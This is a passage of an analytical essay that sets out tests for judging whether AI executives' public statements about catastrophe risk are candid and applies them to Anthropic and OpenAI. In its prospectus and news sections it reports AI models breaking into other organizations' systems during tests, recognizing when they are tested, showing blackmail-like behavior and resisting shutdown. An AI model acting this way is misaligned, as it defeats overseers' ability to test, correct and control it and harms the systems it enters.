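The critic therefore needs a comparison group, such as academics who know the field but have no stake in an AI company. If these academics are also precise about cures and vague about catastrophe, the asymmetry is weak evidence about executives. If only the executives answer this way, their position at an AI company becomes a more plausible explanation.

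### Audience

The same executive may speak to investors, a legislative committee and his staff, and give public interviews, within a few weeks. A critic can compare what he says in each setting about one question, such as whether his company can control its next model.

Supran and Oreskes similarly sorted ExxonMobil's documents by how easily the public could see them. Among the internal documents that took a position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, 80% acknowledged that it was. Among the advertorials that took a position, only 12% acknowledged this, while 81% expressed doubt. Another 12 internal documents and 10 advertorials took no position.

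One test is whether an AI executive's stated beliefs change to suit the audience. He can emphasize different things to different people, because investors need to hear about revenue and staff need to know what to work on. But he fails if he tells investors that cures are ten years away and tells legislators considering a strict law that nobody can forecast what AI will do. He also fails if he tells legislators that the danger is grave enough to justify a subsidy for safety research while assuring customers that it is negligible.

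Statements to different audiences can differ because of legal duties rather than the speaker's candor. A prospectus and a chief executive's podcast also have different authors. Saeri and colleagues studied what companies acknowledge, so they reasonably excluded speeches and interviews unless a company had published them as its official position. A critic comparing audiences needs that excluded material.

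ExxonMobil made a similar complaint, that the 2017 study had obscured the difference between Exxon and Mobil before their merger. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that they had attributed every advertorial to the company that placed it. A critic of AI companies should likewise record who said what, and preferably compare what the same person says to different audiences.

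### Change over time

If an executive stops giving a p(doom), he may have learned something or he may have acquired a reason to keep quiet. To find out which, a critic can put the executive's statements in chronological order and compare them with the dates of new evidence, such as a model deceiving its testers or a large survey of experts, and of changes in incentives, such as a share sale, a lawsuit or a bill that would affect the company. The critic should choose these events before reading the statements, because afterwards it is easy to find an event that seems to explain any change.

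The executive passes if his worry rises and falls with the evidence, and if he lets that evidence affect what he says about benefits where it is relevant. He fails if he becomes vague when candor starts to hurt his interests and nothing else has changed. ExxonMobil's advertising is a good example of failure. Supran and Oreskes counted nine advertorials promoting doubt in 1997, when governments were preparing to negotiate emissions limits in Kyoto. By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already detected the human effect on the climate.

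The result of such a test depends on when the critic thinks doubt stopped being reasonable. In their study of ExxonMobil, Supran and Oreskes excused documents that doubted warming was real if they dated from 1990 or earlier, and documents that doubted people were causing it if they dated from 1995 or earlier. Those were the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first reached each conclusion. Almost all the internal documents are from before 1990. With these allowances, 80% of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged human-caused warming without doubting it. Without them, only 17% did, while 61% both acknowledged and doubted it and 22% only doubted it.

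AI has no comparable date, because no scientific body has settled how likely a catastrophe is. A critic who thinks reticence became unreasonable in, say, 2025 should show how a different date, or none, would affect the result.

Evidence and incentives also tend to change together. A much more capable model is new evidence about danger and also makes the company more valuable. The most useful tests are events that change only one of them, such as an executive selling all his shares or a legislature dropping a bill. If an executive starts giving a p(doom) a month after leaving the company, he probably hasn't learned much about AI in that month, though he may now be free of a confidentiality agreement or a cautious press office.

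### Private record

Emails, board papers, internal forecasts and testimony under oath can show whether an executive says the same things in private as in public. He clearly fails this test if he tells interviewers that he has no estimate of the risk of catastrophe but tells his board that it is about 20%. If his private messages show him changing his mind about the risk every week, they support his claim not to know.

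Most records are less clear than that. In 1982 an internal Exxon briefing said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but it also gave a best estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. Someone could quote the first statement to show that Exxon was honestly unsure, or the second to show that it knew warming was coming. Supran and Oreskes found both acknowledgement and uncertainty in the internal documents, but mostly uncertainty in the advertorials. Critics of AI companies should therefore look for omissions in public statements as well as contradictions.

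Private documents usually become public because somebody leaks them or a court demands them, and the most damaging ones attract the most attention. ExxonMobil accused its critics of cherry-picking and challenged the public to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes accepted the challenge and included the papers the company had offered in its own defense. The company complained that they had examined less than 3% of its advertorials in The New York Times. Supran and Oreskes replied that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change. They had since analyzed 1,448 advertisements, which they said strengthened their conclusion.

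Supran and Oreskes also presented a 1983 report showing that Mobil knew about the danger long before its advertising campaign. According to the report, doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by about 1.7 to 3.3°C if other effects didn't offset this, and public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. This evidence partly answers the complaint that they treated Exxon and Mobil as one company. However, the report mentioned considerable scientific uncertainty, which they accept was a valid point in 1983.

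A safety researcher's memo shows only what the researcher thought, so a critic would need further evidence that the chief executive had read it and agreed. Jokes can also be mistaken for evidence, since an engineer who writes "we're all doomed" after a long day isn't estimating a probability. And this test is better at catching liars than rationalizers, who would say the same things in private as in public.

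### Conduct

An executive who really can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 50% has good reasons to find out more and avoid irreversible decisions. A critic can look at how much his company spends on safety research and outside testing, what it has promised to do if tests go badly, and which laws it supports. He passes if the company pays for information that might force it to slow down, and keeps its promises when they become inconvenient. He fails if he claims not to know the danger while blocking cheap tests that would tell him more, or if he plans as though he were sure everything will be fine.

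An executive's conduct can't reveal how likely they think catastrophe is, because conduct also depends on how bad they think it would be. A company might spend a billion dollars a year on safety because it thinks catastrophe is likely, or because even a 0.1% chance of human extinction seems worth spending that much to reduce. The same spending could also make its products more reliable or improve its reputation.

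Outsiders often have to rely on a company's own account of its conduct, which Saeri and colleagues warn can make the company look better or worse than it is. A better test is whether the company keeps dated commitments that outsiders can verify, such as a promise to publish test results before releasing a model.

### Reversed interest

The last test is to look for situations where humility would put the speaker at a disadvantage. It resembles Bostrom and Ord's reversal test for objections to enhancing human intelligence. They ask people who think that raising intelligence would have bad consequences whether lowering it would be good. Most would say no, which implies that today's level is a local optimum, better than anything slightly above or below it.

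Only a few possible levels can be local optima, so it would be surprising if ours were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who opposes both raising and lowering the level owes an explanation. If they can't give a good one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

Some people can give a good explanation for preferring the status quo. Evolution may have made the human heart close to the best size for our bodies, and Americans can admit that the metric system is better but think switching would cost too much. Bostrom and Ord also consider arguments from risk and from the view that we have no duty to create better-off people. They think all of these arguments fail for intelligence, although they concede that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the burden of proof can be met in another way,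 and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believe.

Bostrom and Ord reverse the direction of a proposed change to expose a bias that even a person with no money at stake could have. A critic of AI executives instead keeps the argument for humility and reverses who benefits from it. The argument about local optima doesn't apply here, since "nobody can know" isn't a point on a scale. But in both tests, someone who treats the two cases differently should explain why, and may be able to.

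Suppose an executive says nobody can know how likely a catastrophe is. A critic could check whether he admits similar uncertainty about other things that are hard to predict, where a confident answer would often help him. An investor might ask how soon the next model will pay for itself, a legislator might ask how many cures a safety law would delay, or a journalist might ask how dangerous a rival's model is. The executive passes if he admits to investors that he can't say when the profits will come, and fails if he is sure that the law would lead to thousands of deaths.

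Unlike the equal-standard test, this one can separate careless speakers from self-serving ones. A careless speaker breaks his rule about equally often whether or not it helps him, while a self-serving speaker breaks it mostly when humility would hurt his interests. A critic should therefore check whether the exceptions, taken together, favor the speaker.

It can be hard to tell whether an executive's humility went against his interests. If he tells investors he doesn't know when the company will make a profit, he might lose some of them, but he might also protect himself from a lawsuit if it never does. Clear cases may also be rare, and a critic who searches for them after forming an opinion will probably find the ones that support it.

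### Coding statements fairly

Most of these tests depend on somebody judging how confident or precise a statement is. A critic who already dislikes an executive will tend to hear evasion where an admirer hears care, so they need a procedure that would give both of them roughly the same result. One version is:

1. Choose a period, such as two years, and collect every public statement the executive made in it, using full transcripts instead of clips. If there are too many, take a random sample.
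2. Write the coding rules and publish them before reading the statements.
3. Remove the names of people, companies and products, and mix in statements by other executives and by academics.
4. Have at least two people code each statement separately, and report how often they agree.
5. Give the executive a chance to correct errors before publishing.

A search for statements will miss some, and the critic should find out how many. Saeri and colleagues first collected documents they knew were relevant from 10 very different companies, then chose search terms partly by how many of those documents the terms found. A search will also return some useless results. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 495 sentences about AI from companies' annual reports, they discarded 51 that were headings, vague remarks like "we use AI" or otherwise not about risk.

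Hiding the speaker's identity is difficult because anyone who follows AI may recognize a famous phrase. Coders from outside the field would help, as would separating an executive's remarks about cures from those about catastrophe so that nobody codes one with the other in mind. In the 2017 Exxon study, one of the two authors coded all the documents, and the source of an ExxonMobil advertisement is hard to miss.

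Raw agreement can be misleading, because two coders who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 85% of statements and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

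Supran and Oreskes used a similar measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha. They both coded a random 36 of the 187 documents, and scored 0.85 on whether a document treated climate change as real and human-caused and 0.77 on whether it treated the effects as serious. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, pairs of human coders scored only 0.43 to 0.72 on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. Judging how confident an executive sounds is probably harder still. If two coders can't agree on whether a remark is evasive, a critic shouldn't base an accusation on it.

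Language models could do some of the coding. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the model agreed with human coders slightly better than the coders agreed with each other, at 0.64 to 0.88. But a model might recognize an executive's phrases or code the company that built it leniently, so people would still have to check a sample.

To see how the procedure might work, suppose an executive says in an interview, "AI will probably have ended most blindness by 2035." Later the interviewer asks how likely AI is to have caused a catastrophe by 2035, and he replies, "I can't put odds on that. Nobody can." The coders score commitment from 0 (none) to 3 ("will" or "won't"). They score precision about likelihood from 0 (no information) to 3 (a single number), with 1 for a rough comparison and 2 for a range.

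| | Blindness | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 2 ("probably") | 0 |
| Precision about likelihood | 1 (more likely than not) | 0 |
| Who supplied the date | The executive | The interviewer |
| Who raised the subject | The executive | The interviewer |
| Condition attached | None | None |
| Reason for giving no odds | Not applicable | "Nobody can" |

The executive scores two points higher on commitment and one point higher on precision about blindness than about the catastrophe. The coders can't mark him down for not dating the catastrophe, since the interviewer supplied the date. If his reason means that nobody can judge the odds of unprecedented things AI might do by 2035, his remark about blindness contradicts it. He might argue, for example, that treatments for the most common causes of blindness are already doing well in trials. The coders should record any defense he gives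 but not invent one for him.

One pair like this could easily be a coincidence. A critic would want dozens of pairs and would compare their average gap with that of academics answering the same questions.

ExxonMobil hired a communication researcher, Kimberly Neuendorf, to review the 2017 study. Supran and Oreskes complain that the company cited her criticisms in the journal without saying that it had paid her. The company should have disclosed the payment, but the payment doesn't show that her criticisms are wrong. If a company's critics publish the statements they coded and the rules they used, anyone can check such a dispute, including people the company has paid.

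### Weighing the results

Bayes' rule can combine the results. It multiplies the initial odds that the executive's silence is self-serving rather than principled by how many times more often self-serving speakers produce each result than principled ones do. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody has measured how often either kind of speaker fails these tests.

Suppose an executive who is equally likely to be self-serving or principled speaks more precisely about cures than about catastrophe. Suppose also that 90% of self-serving speakers show this asymmetry, and that 60% of principled speakers do too, because medicine has better records and journalists ask about the two subjects differently. The asymmetry is then 1.5 times as common among self-serving speakers, which raises the probability that the executive is self-serving from 50% to 60%.

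Nearly all self-serving speakers show the asymmetry, but most principled speakers do too, so it is weak evidence of self-serving silence. Critics tend to forget the 60% figure for principled speakers. If it were 85%, the asymmetry would raise the probability that a speaker is self-serving only to about 51%, and if it were 30%, the probability would be 75%. A comparison group of academics would help to estimate the rate among principled speakers.

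Now suppose the executive also changes his message between audiences, which 60% of self-serving speakers and 20% of principled speakers do. This result is three times as common among the self-serving. If the two signs are independent within each group, the odds become 1.5 × 3, or 4.5 to one, a probability of about 82%. The full set of possibilities is:

| Asymmetry | Message changes between audiences | Probability that silence is self-serving |
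|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82% |
| Yes | No | 43% |
| No | Yes | 43% |
| No | No | 11% |

If an executive is confident about benefits and reticent about catastrophe but tells everyone the same thing, that consistency makes it slightly more likely that the executive is principled. A critic who reports only failed tests would miss this evidence.

The starting odds matter as well. If a critic initially saw only a 20% chance that the silence was self-serving, the two signs together would raise it to about 53%. If she became suspicious because she noticed the asymmetry, she can't count that evidence again. The calculation also leaves out speakers who have no estimate to disclose.

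The 82% depends on the two signs being independent, which they often aren't. A single sentence, such as a promise of cures in a video for investors, might count towards both. A press office may also have told the executive both to be upbeat with investors and never to give a p(doom). Suppose that in both groups, every speaker who changes their message between audiences also shows the asymmetry. Then 60% of self-serving speakers and 20% of principled ones show both signs, and the odds are three to one, or 75%. The asymmetry adds nothing in this case, because the audience shift alone would also give 75%.

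The error grows with the number of tests. If an executive failed all seven, and each failure were 1.5 times as common among self-serving speakers, a critic who treated the failures as independent would put the probability that the executive is self-serving at about 94%. If all seven failures came from a single habit, such as always following the press office's script, they would be no stronger evidence than one failure, and the probability would still be 60%.

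A result that either principled or self-serving speakers seldom produce is worth more than a long list of common ones. Suppose that 70% of principled speakers would still admit uncertainty when doing so was clearly against their interests, but only 20% of self-serving ones would. If the executive with an 82% probability of being self-serving then told investors, just before a share sale, that he couldn't say when the promised cures would arrive, that probability would fall to about 56%, assuming that this result is independent of the others.

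## What do the tests show for Anthropic and OpenAI?

Anthropic does fairly well on the tests about catastrophe and worse on those about benefits, because Dario Amodei broke his own rules about promising cures. OpenAI's record is harder to grade. Sam Altman warned bluntly about extinction until 2023 and then wrote mostly about abundance, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a prospectus to compare with his speeches. Neither man regularly says that nobody can know how likely a catastrophe is, so the original charge hardly applies to them. The tests can still show whether they stayed frank about danger and restrained about benefits when money was at stake.

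### The rules Amodei set himself

Amodei began his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. He gave four reasons. He thought he could make more difference by talking about risks, because market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did about them. He thought AI companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists, and that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for praising what you own. He disliked leaders who sounded like prophets. He thought science-fiction language made people take the subject less seriously. He expected that he and Anthropic would keep talking a lot about risks.

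This is a rule of reticence too, but it covers benefits, and an AI company that follows it gives up some free advertising. Amodei made an exception later in the same essay by listing diseases that AI might end. He explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for". He also wrote that risks, like benefits, need careful discussion, which means avoiding "doomerism", a term that for him includes the belief that doom is inevitable. He has therefore committed himself to much the same standard for benefits and risks, and it is fair to hold him to it.

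### The August post

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast and on X that Amodei's warnings had helped fuel a backlash in the United States, particularly against data centers. He asked Amodei to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to The Indian Express (2026). Amodei replied on August 15 in a long post on X, which Ma (2026) calls unusual because he generally avoids social media. Amodei said that his messaging had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits".

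Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that Amodei cited *Machines of Loving Grace* as evidence. That is an awkward choice, since he opens the essay by admitting that he and Anthropic hadn't talked much about the benefits. He may be right about the period since then, in which he has published one long essay on the benefits and one on the risks. Nobody seems to have counted how often he discusses each in interviews, where most people hear him.

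The rest of the post is better evidence of candor. Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises, and that this was "totally on us". He rejected the "glitzy marketing campaign" that some people had urged on Anthropic, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. He thought that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", that most people found it deceptive, and that only actually curing cancer would win them over.

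Constantin points out that Anthropic was then weeks from a listing that its backers expected to value it at $2 trillion, a price that depended almost entirely on what the technology would do later. Confidence about cures would have helped the listing, but Amodei admitted that the industry had little to show. His admission meets the reversed-interest test, though imperfectly, because Baker had just accused him of damaging the industry's reputation, and conceding a fault can win trust.

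Amodei's remark about cancer is also easy to misread. He said that promising a cure no longer persuades anyone, not that he doubted AI would cure cancer. So if he later predicted the end of cancer, he would be ignoring his own advice about what to say, but not contradicting any belief he had stated.

### Warnings before the sale

Three weeks later the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the leading AI labs were "gambling with our lives", as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports. His colleague Evan Hubinger then gave his estimate of more than 10%.

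Hubinger's figure offers a rare check on whether Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the public a lower estimate of the risk than his staff would. He doesn't appear to. His range of 10–25% has the same lower end as Hubinger's, although it may include disasters short of extinction. But one outspoken researcher can't show what a whole company thinks, and colleagues with much higher or lower estimates may not have made them public.

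On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his argument that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if companies used it to make AI safe, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Associated Press reports that Amodei also warned that month that in as little as six months to a year, AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet.

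That warning has a short deadline, so people will be able to judge by September 2027 whether he was right. But it is weaker than it sounds, because he said only that AI "could" be capable of taking over the internet, and a system might have that ability without ever trying to use it.

Warnings have helped Anthropic, even though a call to slow down seems an odd thing to publish just before selling shares in a company that makes its money from new models. The website The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had for five years lost unusually little by discussing existential risk, because the subject set it apart as the safety-conscious laboratory. Warnings in the prospectus would be different, because officers and directors have to sign it and banks have to underwrite the sale.

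### What the prospectus says about catastrophe

Wang and Soni of Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing in September. Of the 261 pages in its main body, roughly 80 covered risks and 48 described the business. The longer version that Anthropic made public on October 26 had 93 pages on risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the length of the risk section with those in other technology companies' filings. Anthropic's had about 69,800 words. The next longest in her comparison, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, had 50,400, and Meta's had 15,600.

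In a document that Mills calls "an unusually candid warning", Anthropic tells investors that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them, and that four of its models got into other organizations' systems without permission during security tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so misbehavior by a model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Wang and Soni add that Anthropic says its models may recognize when it is testing them, which it calls "a significant limitation" on judging whether they are safe.

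The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same filing. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats making AI do what people want as a fairly ordinary problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, so it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

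The wording supports him on one point. Anthropic tells investors that concerns about catastrophic or existential risk have come from people "within our organization" as well as from outside researchers, regulators and others, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. But it doesn't say there whether the company shares those concerns. Anthropic writes "we believe" elsewhere in the filing, for instance when it says that the market will reward trustworthy AI, but it doesn't use those words about extinction in the passages that journalists quote.

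Mowshowitz and the journalists mostly judged the filing by different standards. The journalists compared it with other companies' prospectuses, and any mention of extinction looks frank next to Meta's. Mowshowitz compared it with the danger as he sees it and with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. On the coding scheme, the filing scores high on how often it mentions danger, low on commitment, and lower still on precision. None of these accounts reports a probability in the filing, though Amodei, the chief executive, has given one in public several times. Lawyers would have good reasons to leave out a figure that somebody could later use against the company in court, but an investor who read only the filing would learn less about Amodei's view than someone who had heard him on a podcast.

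Admitting a risk of extinction may also put investors off less than admitting other risks. Mowshowitz jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. An investor who believes in that risk can't escape it by buying something else, so it gives him little reason to pay less for Anthropic. After a smaller disaster, shareholders would still be alive to bear the losses. CBS News quotes Anthropic's admission that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. That admission and the company's admission that its models broke into real systems are therefore better evidence of frankness than its more famous line about humanity.

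Press accounts conflict about another admission of this kind. Mills reports that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, have already shown behavior resembling blackmail and attempts to resist shutdown. IBTimes UK reports that the company was describing advanced future systems and wasn't alleging that Claude behaves this way now. The two accounts may draw on different passages. The discrepancy matters because admitting a problem in a current product would show more candor than warning about a future one.

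The law required most of this, so even the riskier admissions are weaker evidence than voluntary ones. The share sale also succeeded despite them. Anthropic had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83, and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

### Ten days in November

On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors. In it, Amodei forecast the end of cancer and three other kinds of illness. In the clip that people shared, he then said he believed that the company that gets the risks right would also have "the license to operate" (transcribed in *Disease relics*, Reece, 2026).

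So he did mention danger right after the forecast, but as something a good company can turn to its advantage. He said "if we do this right" in a separate sentence, so he didn't make the cures depend on avoiding the danger. Reece, a software developer, thought the clip made the most compelling case he had seen for Anthropic's approach, but doubted it would win people's trust, because too much gloom might put them off every AI company.

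The video breaks at least two of the rules Amodei gave in 2024. He promotes his own financial interests by praising his company's prospects to people who may buy its shares, and his talk of an "age of miracles" is the kind of language he had said he disliked in others. As Kalinic points out, the video also ignores what Amodei wrote in August about the cliché of curing cancer. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour called the video's claims "insane things to say in an IPO pitch".

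Three days later Amodei spoke to investors again, at an event held by JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks leading the sale. Gomez reports in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* that he said Anthropic "tends to under promise and over deliver". He added that the company wasn't going to go out and say it would solve this problem and that problem, though he had named four such problems in the video. Perhaps he was thinking of Anthropic's products rather than what AI in general would achieve, but a listener who had seen the video could easily have missed the distinction.

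On November 19, the day of the listing, he was more careful. According to Business Today, he said he believed that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, "could compress a century" of progress in science and medicine into ten years. He also said that results so far were early and that clinical trials still take time. This is close to what he wrote in 2024.

| Date (2026) | Setting | On cures | On danger |
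|---|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Post on X | The promise is a cliché, and AI companies haven't delivered | Denies having been too negative |
| October 26 | Prospectus | AI could bring cures within reach | Reports concerns about existential risk |
| November 10 | Video for investors | Four kinds of illness gone in under a decade | The company that gets the risks right will earn trust |
| November 13 | Bank event for investors | Anthropic under-promises | "Very paranoid" about safety |
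| November 19 | Public statement on listing | Could fit a century of progress into a decade | Misuse, economic disruption and loss of control |

The boldest forecast of cures came in a video made to sell shares, as a critic would predict. But the modest remark on November 13 was also for investors, so the difference isn't simply between what investors and the public were told. The video looks more like a lapse than a policy. It was 42 minutes long, and nearly all the coverage is about a few sentences.

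New evidence doesn't explain the jump from August to November. Anthropic had bought several biotech startups and said in October that it had begun looking for drugs itself, according to Kalinic. Those are investments rather than results. The prospect of a share sale doesn't neatly explain the jump either, because Amodei already had that prospect in August, when he was humble.

His statements about danger changed less. He discussed it on all five occasions, although in August only because Baker had raised it, but the published accounts include no estimate of its likelihood. In September 2025 he had given odds for both good and bad outcomes in a single answer. In the video for investors, he gave a deadline for the cures but no odds for the danger, so he failed the matched-questions test that he had passed a year earlier.

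### What Anthropic has done

In one sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research, according to a company figure that Wang and Soni report. That sounds low for a company whose chief executive sees perhaps a one in four chance of things going very badly. But the figure covers only one week and leaves out safety researchers' pay, and some safety research needs little computing power. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic didn't disclose its total spending on safety, but it did admit that safety has to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, and that the returns are unclear.

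Ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Anthropic released a new version of Opus, one of its most capable models. Critics can fairly call that bad timing, but it isn't quite hypocrisy, because he had asked for the industry to slow down together. A company can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still develop models as fast as its competitors until that limit exists.

It is less clear what Anthropic has promised to do by itself. According to Mowshowitz, the filing commits it to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but leaves the rest of the pacing plan to the industry. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Yet on the day of the listing, Amodei promised "unequivocally" that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems for "as long as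 is necessary" to be confident they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

The promise and the filing are consistent if the promise covers only models that Anthropic itself finds unsafe, while the filing is about slowing progress in general. The promise would then matter only if outsiders could tell when Anthropic wasn't confident enough that a model was safe. A good test will come if Anthropic ever holds back a finished model for safety reasons while a competitor releases a similar one.

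Some critics think Anthropic has already failed the conduct test. A post summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from an online forum for effective altruists, accuses the company of quietly weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that tie its safeguards to what its models can do, partly by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses. If that is right, the company's promises to take as long as necessary deserve some suspicion, because it has rewritten such promises before.

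Samin, another critic, makes a charge that falls under the audience test. He claims that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who works on policy, talks about the dangers of advanced AI in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when they meet government officials. Samin tells Anthropic's employees to ask the officials themselves. That would be the right way to find out, but the charge remains an opponent's allegation until officials say publicly what they heard. Some public evidence counts against the charge. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

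Hardly any of Anthropic's private record is public. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy organizations alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Proving that they did so knowingly would require evidence of what people inside the companies believed, so the case could eventually produce the emails and memos needed for the private-record test.

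### Altman's warnings up to 2023

Altman's early warnings were at least as stark as anything Amodei has said. In a 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat, because other threats that were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus, were unlikely to kill everyone. He gave no percentage, but he compared the dangers by likelihood and severity, which conveys more than "non-zero" does. He soon published a second post asking governments to regulate the technology.

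He was still speaking this way in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI's successful release of ChatGPT. He told the journalist Connie Loizos that the good case was so good that describing it makes you sound crazy, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He described both outcomes vividly and gave odds for neither, so on that occasion he treated them alike.

OpenAI's official statements matched Altman's. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, he wrote that the company would operate as if the risks were existential, but would be delighted if the people who called them fictitious turned out to be right. That July, OpenAI announced a research team for controlling AI much smarter than people, and said that such AI might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

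Altman was vaguer when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the line from the 2015 post, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that he hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". Two weeks later he signed the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

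This looks bad under the audience test, because senators with the power to regulate Altman's company heard "quite wrong", while newspaper readers soon heard "extinction". But Blumenthal had suggested the answer about jobs to him, and most witnesses follow a senator's lead. Altman also used the hearing to ask for a federal agency that would license powerful models, which would be a strange request if he were trying to persuade legislators that there was little to fear. Critics reply that licenses would have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals, so the request doesn't establish his motives.

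### Altman's forecasts since 2024

Altman has since said more about what AI will bring and when. In "The Intelligence Age", the September 2024 essay that leaves out extinction, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from then would be late 2032. In December 2024, at The New York Times' DealBook conference, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". He said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had expressed don't arise at the moment of AGI, and he expected a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence.

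He also forecast that the danger would come later, so he wasn't claiming that nobody could know. Anyone can ask for the reasons behind that forecast. But if the danger comes with superintelligence, and superintelligence may be eight years away, he has given a rough date for the danger without saying how great it is.

"The Gentle Singularity", Altman's essay of June 2025, shows the contrast in precision most clearly. He wrote that the takeoff had started, that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots doing real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He acknowledged serious safety problems and wanted to solve alignment, which means getting AI to act on what people really want, before making superintelligence widely available. But his example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes, whereas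 ten years earlier it had been a machine that wipes out humanity.

OpenAI itself struck a slightly better balance. In a November 2025 statement on AI progress, it expected AI to make very small scientific discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028, while admitting that it could be wrong. It called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and said firmly that nobody should deploy such systems without a reliable way to control them. But it gave no dates or level of confidence for those risks, as it had for the benefits.

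Altman's tone may have changed because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without a disaster, which should have made anyone who had expected early systems to be dangerous less worried. But this evidence is mostly about weak systems, and his warnings had always been about much stronger ones, which by his own account were getting closer. His incentives also changed over the same period. OpenAI was raising billions of dollars and had begun planning to give up the structure in which a nonprofit controlled the business. The change-over-time test can't show whether the evidence or the incentives changed his tone, because either could have made him sound less worried.

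In September 2026 Altman supported Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. According to Wang and Soni, that month's news included a report that an OpenAI model had breached Australia's health-system database. So Altman's worry, or at least his talk of it, seems to have risen again with the evidence, which counts in his favor. But he may equally have wanted to avoid looking more reckless than Amodei, who had just spoken up.

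It is hard to find a clear case in which humility would have gone against Altman's interests. His remark to the DealBook audience that AGI would "matter much less" seems modest and might have disappointed investors, but an AGI that came early and mattered little might also have suited OpenAI. Under its contract at the time, Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had achieved AGI. A better example comes from Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI. In August 2026 she wrote that AI could cure all diseases, but only if people built the infrastructure to turn intelligence into cures, which she called "a high bar". She was frustrated that some people assume smarter models will lead directly to cures. Outsiders can look into the condition she attached to her forecast, and she had an interest in leaving it out.

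### OpenAI's promises and its private papers

When OpenAI set up its team for controlling superintelligence in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. That promise is easier to check than most because it had a number and a deadline. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI moved some of the research to other teams, but within a year it had dropped its clearest commitment to solving a problem that it had told the public could lead to human extinction.

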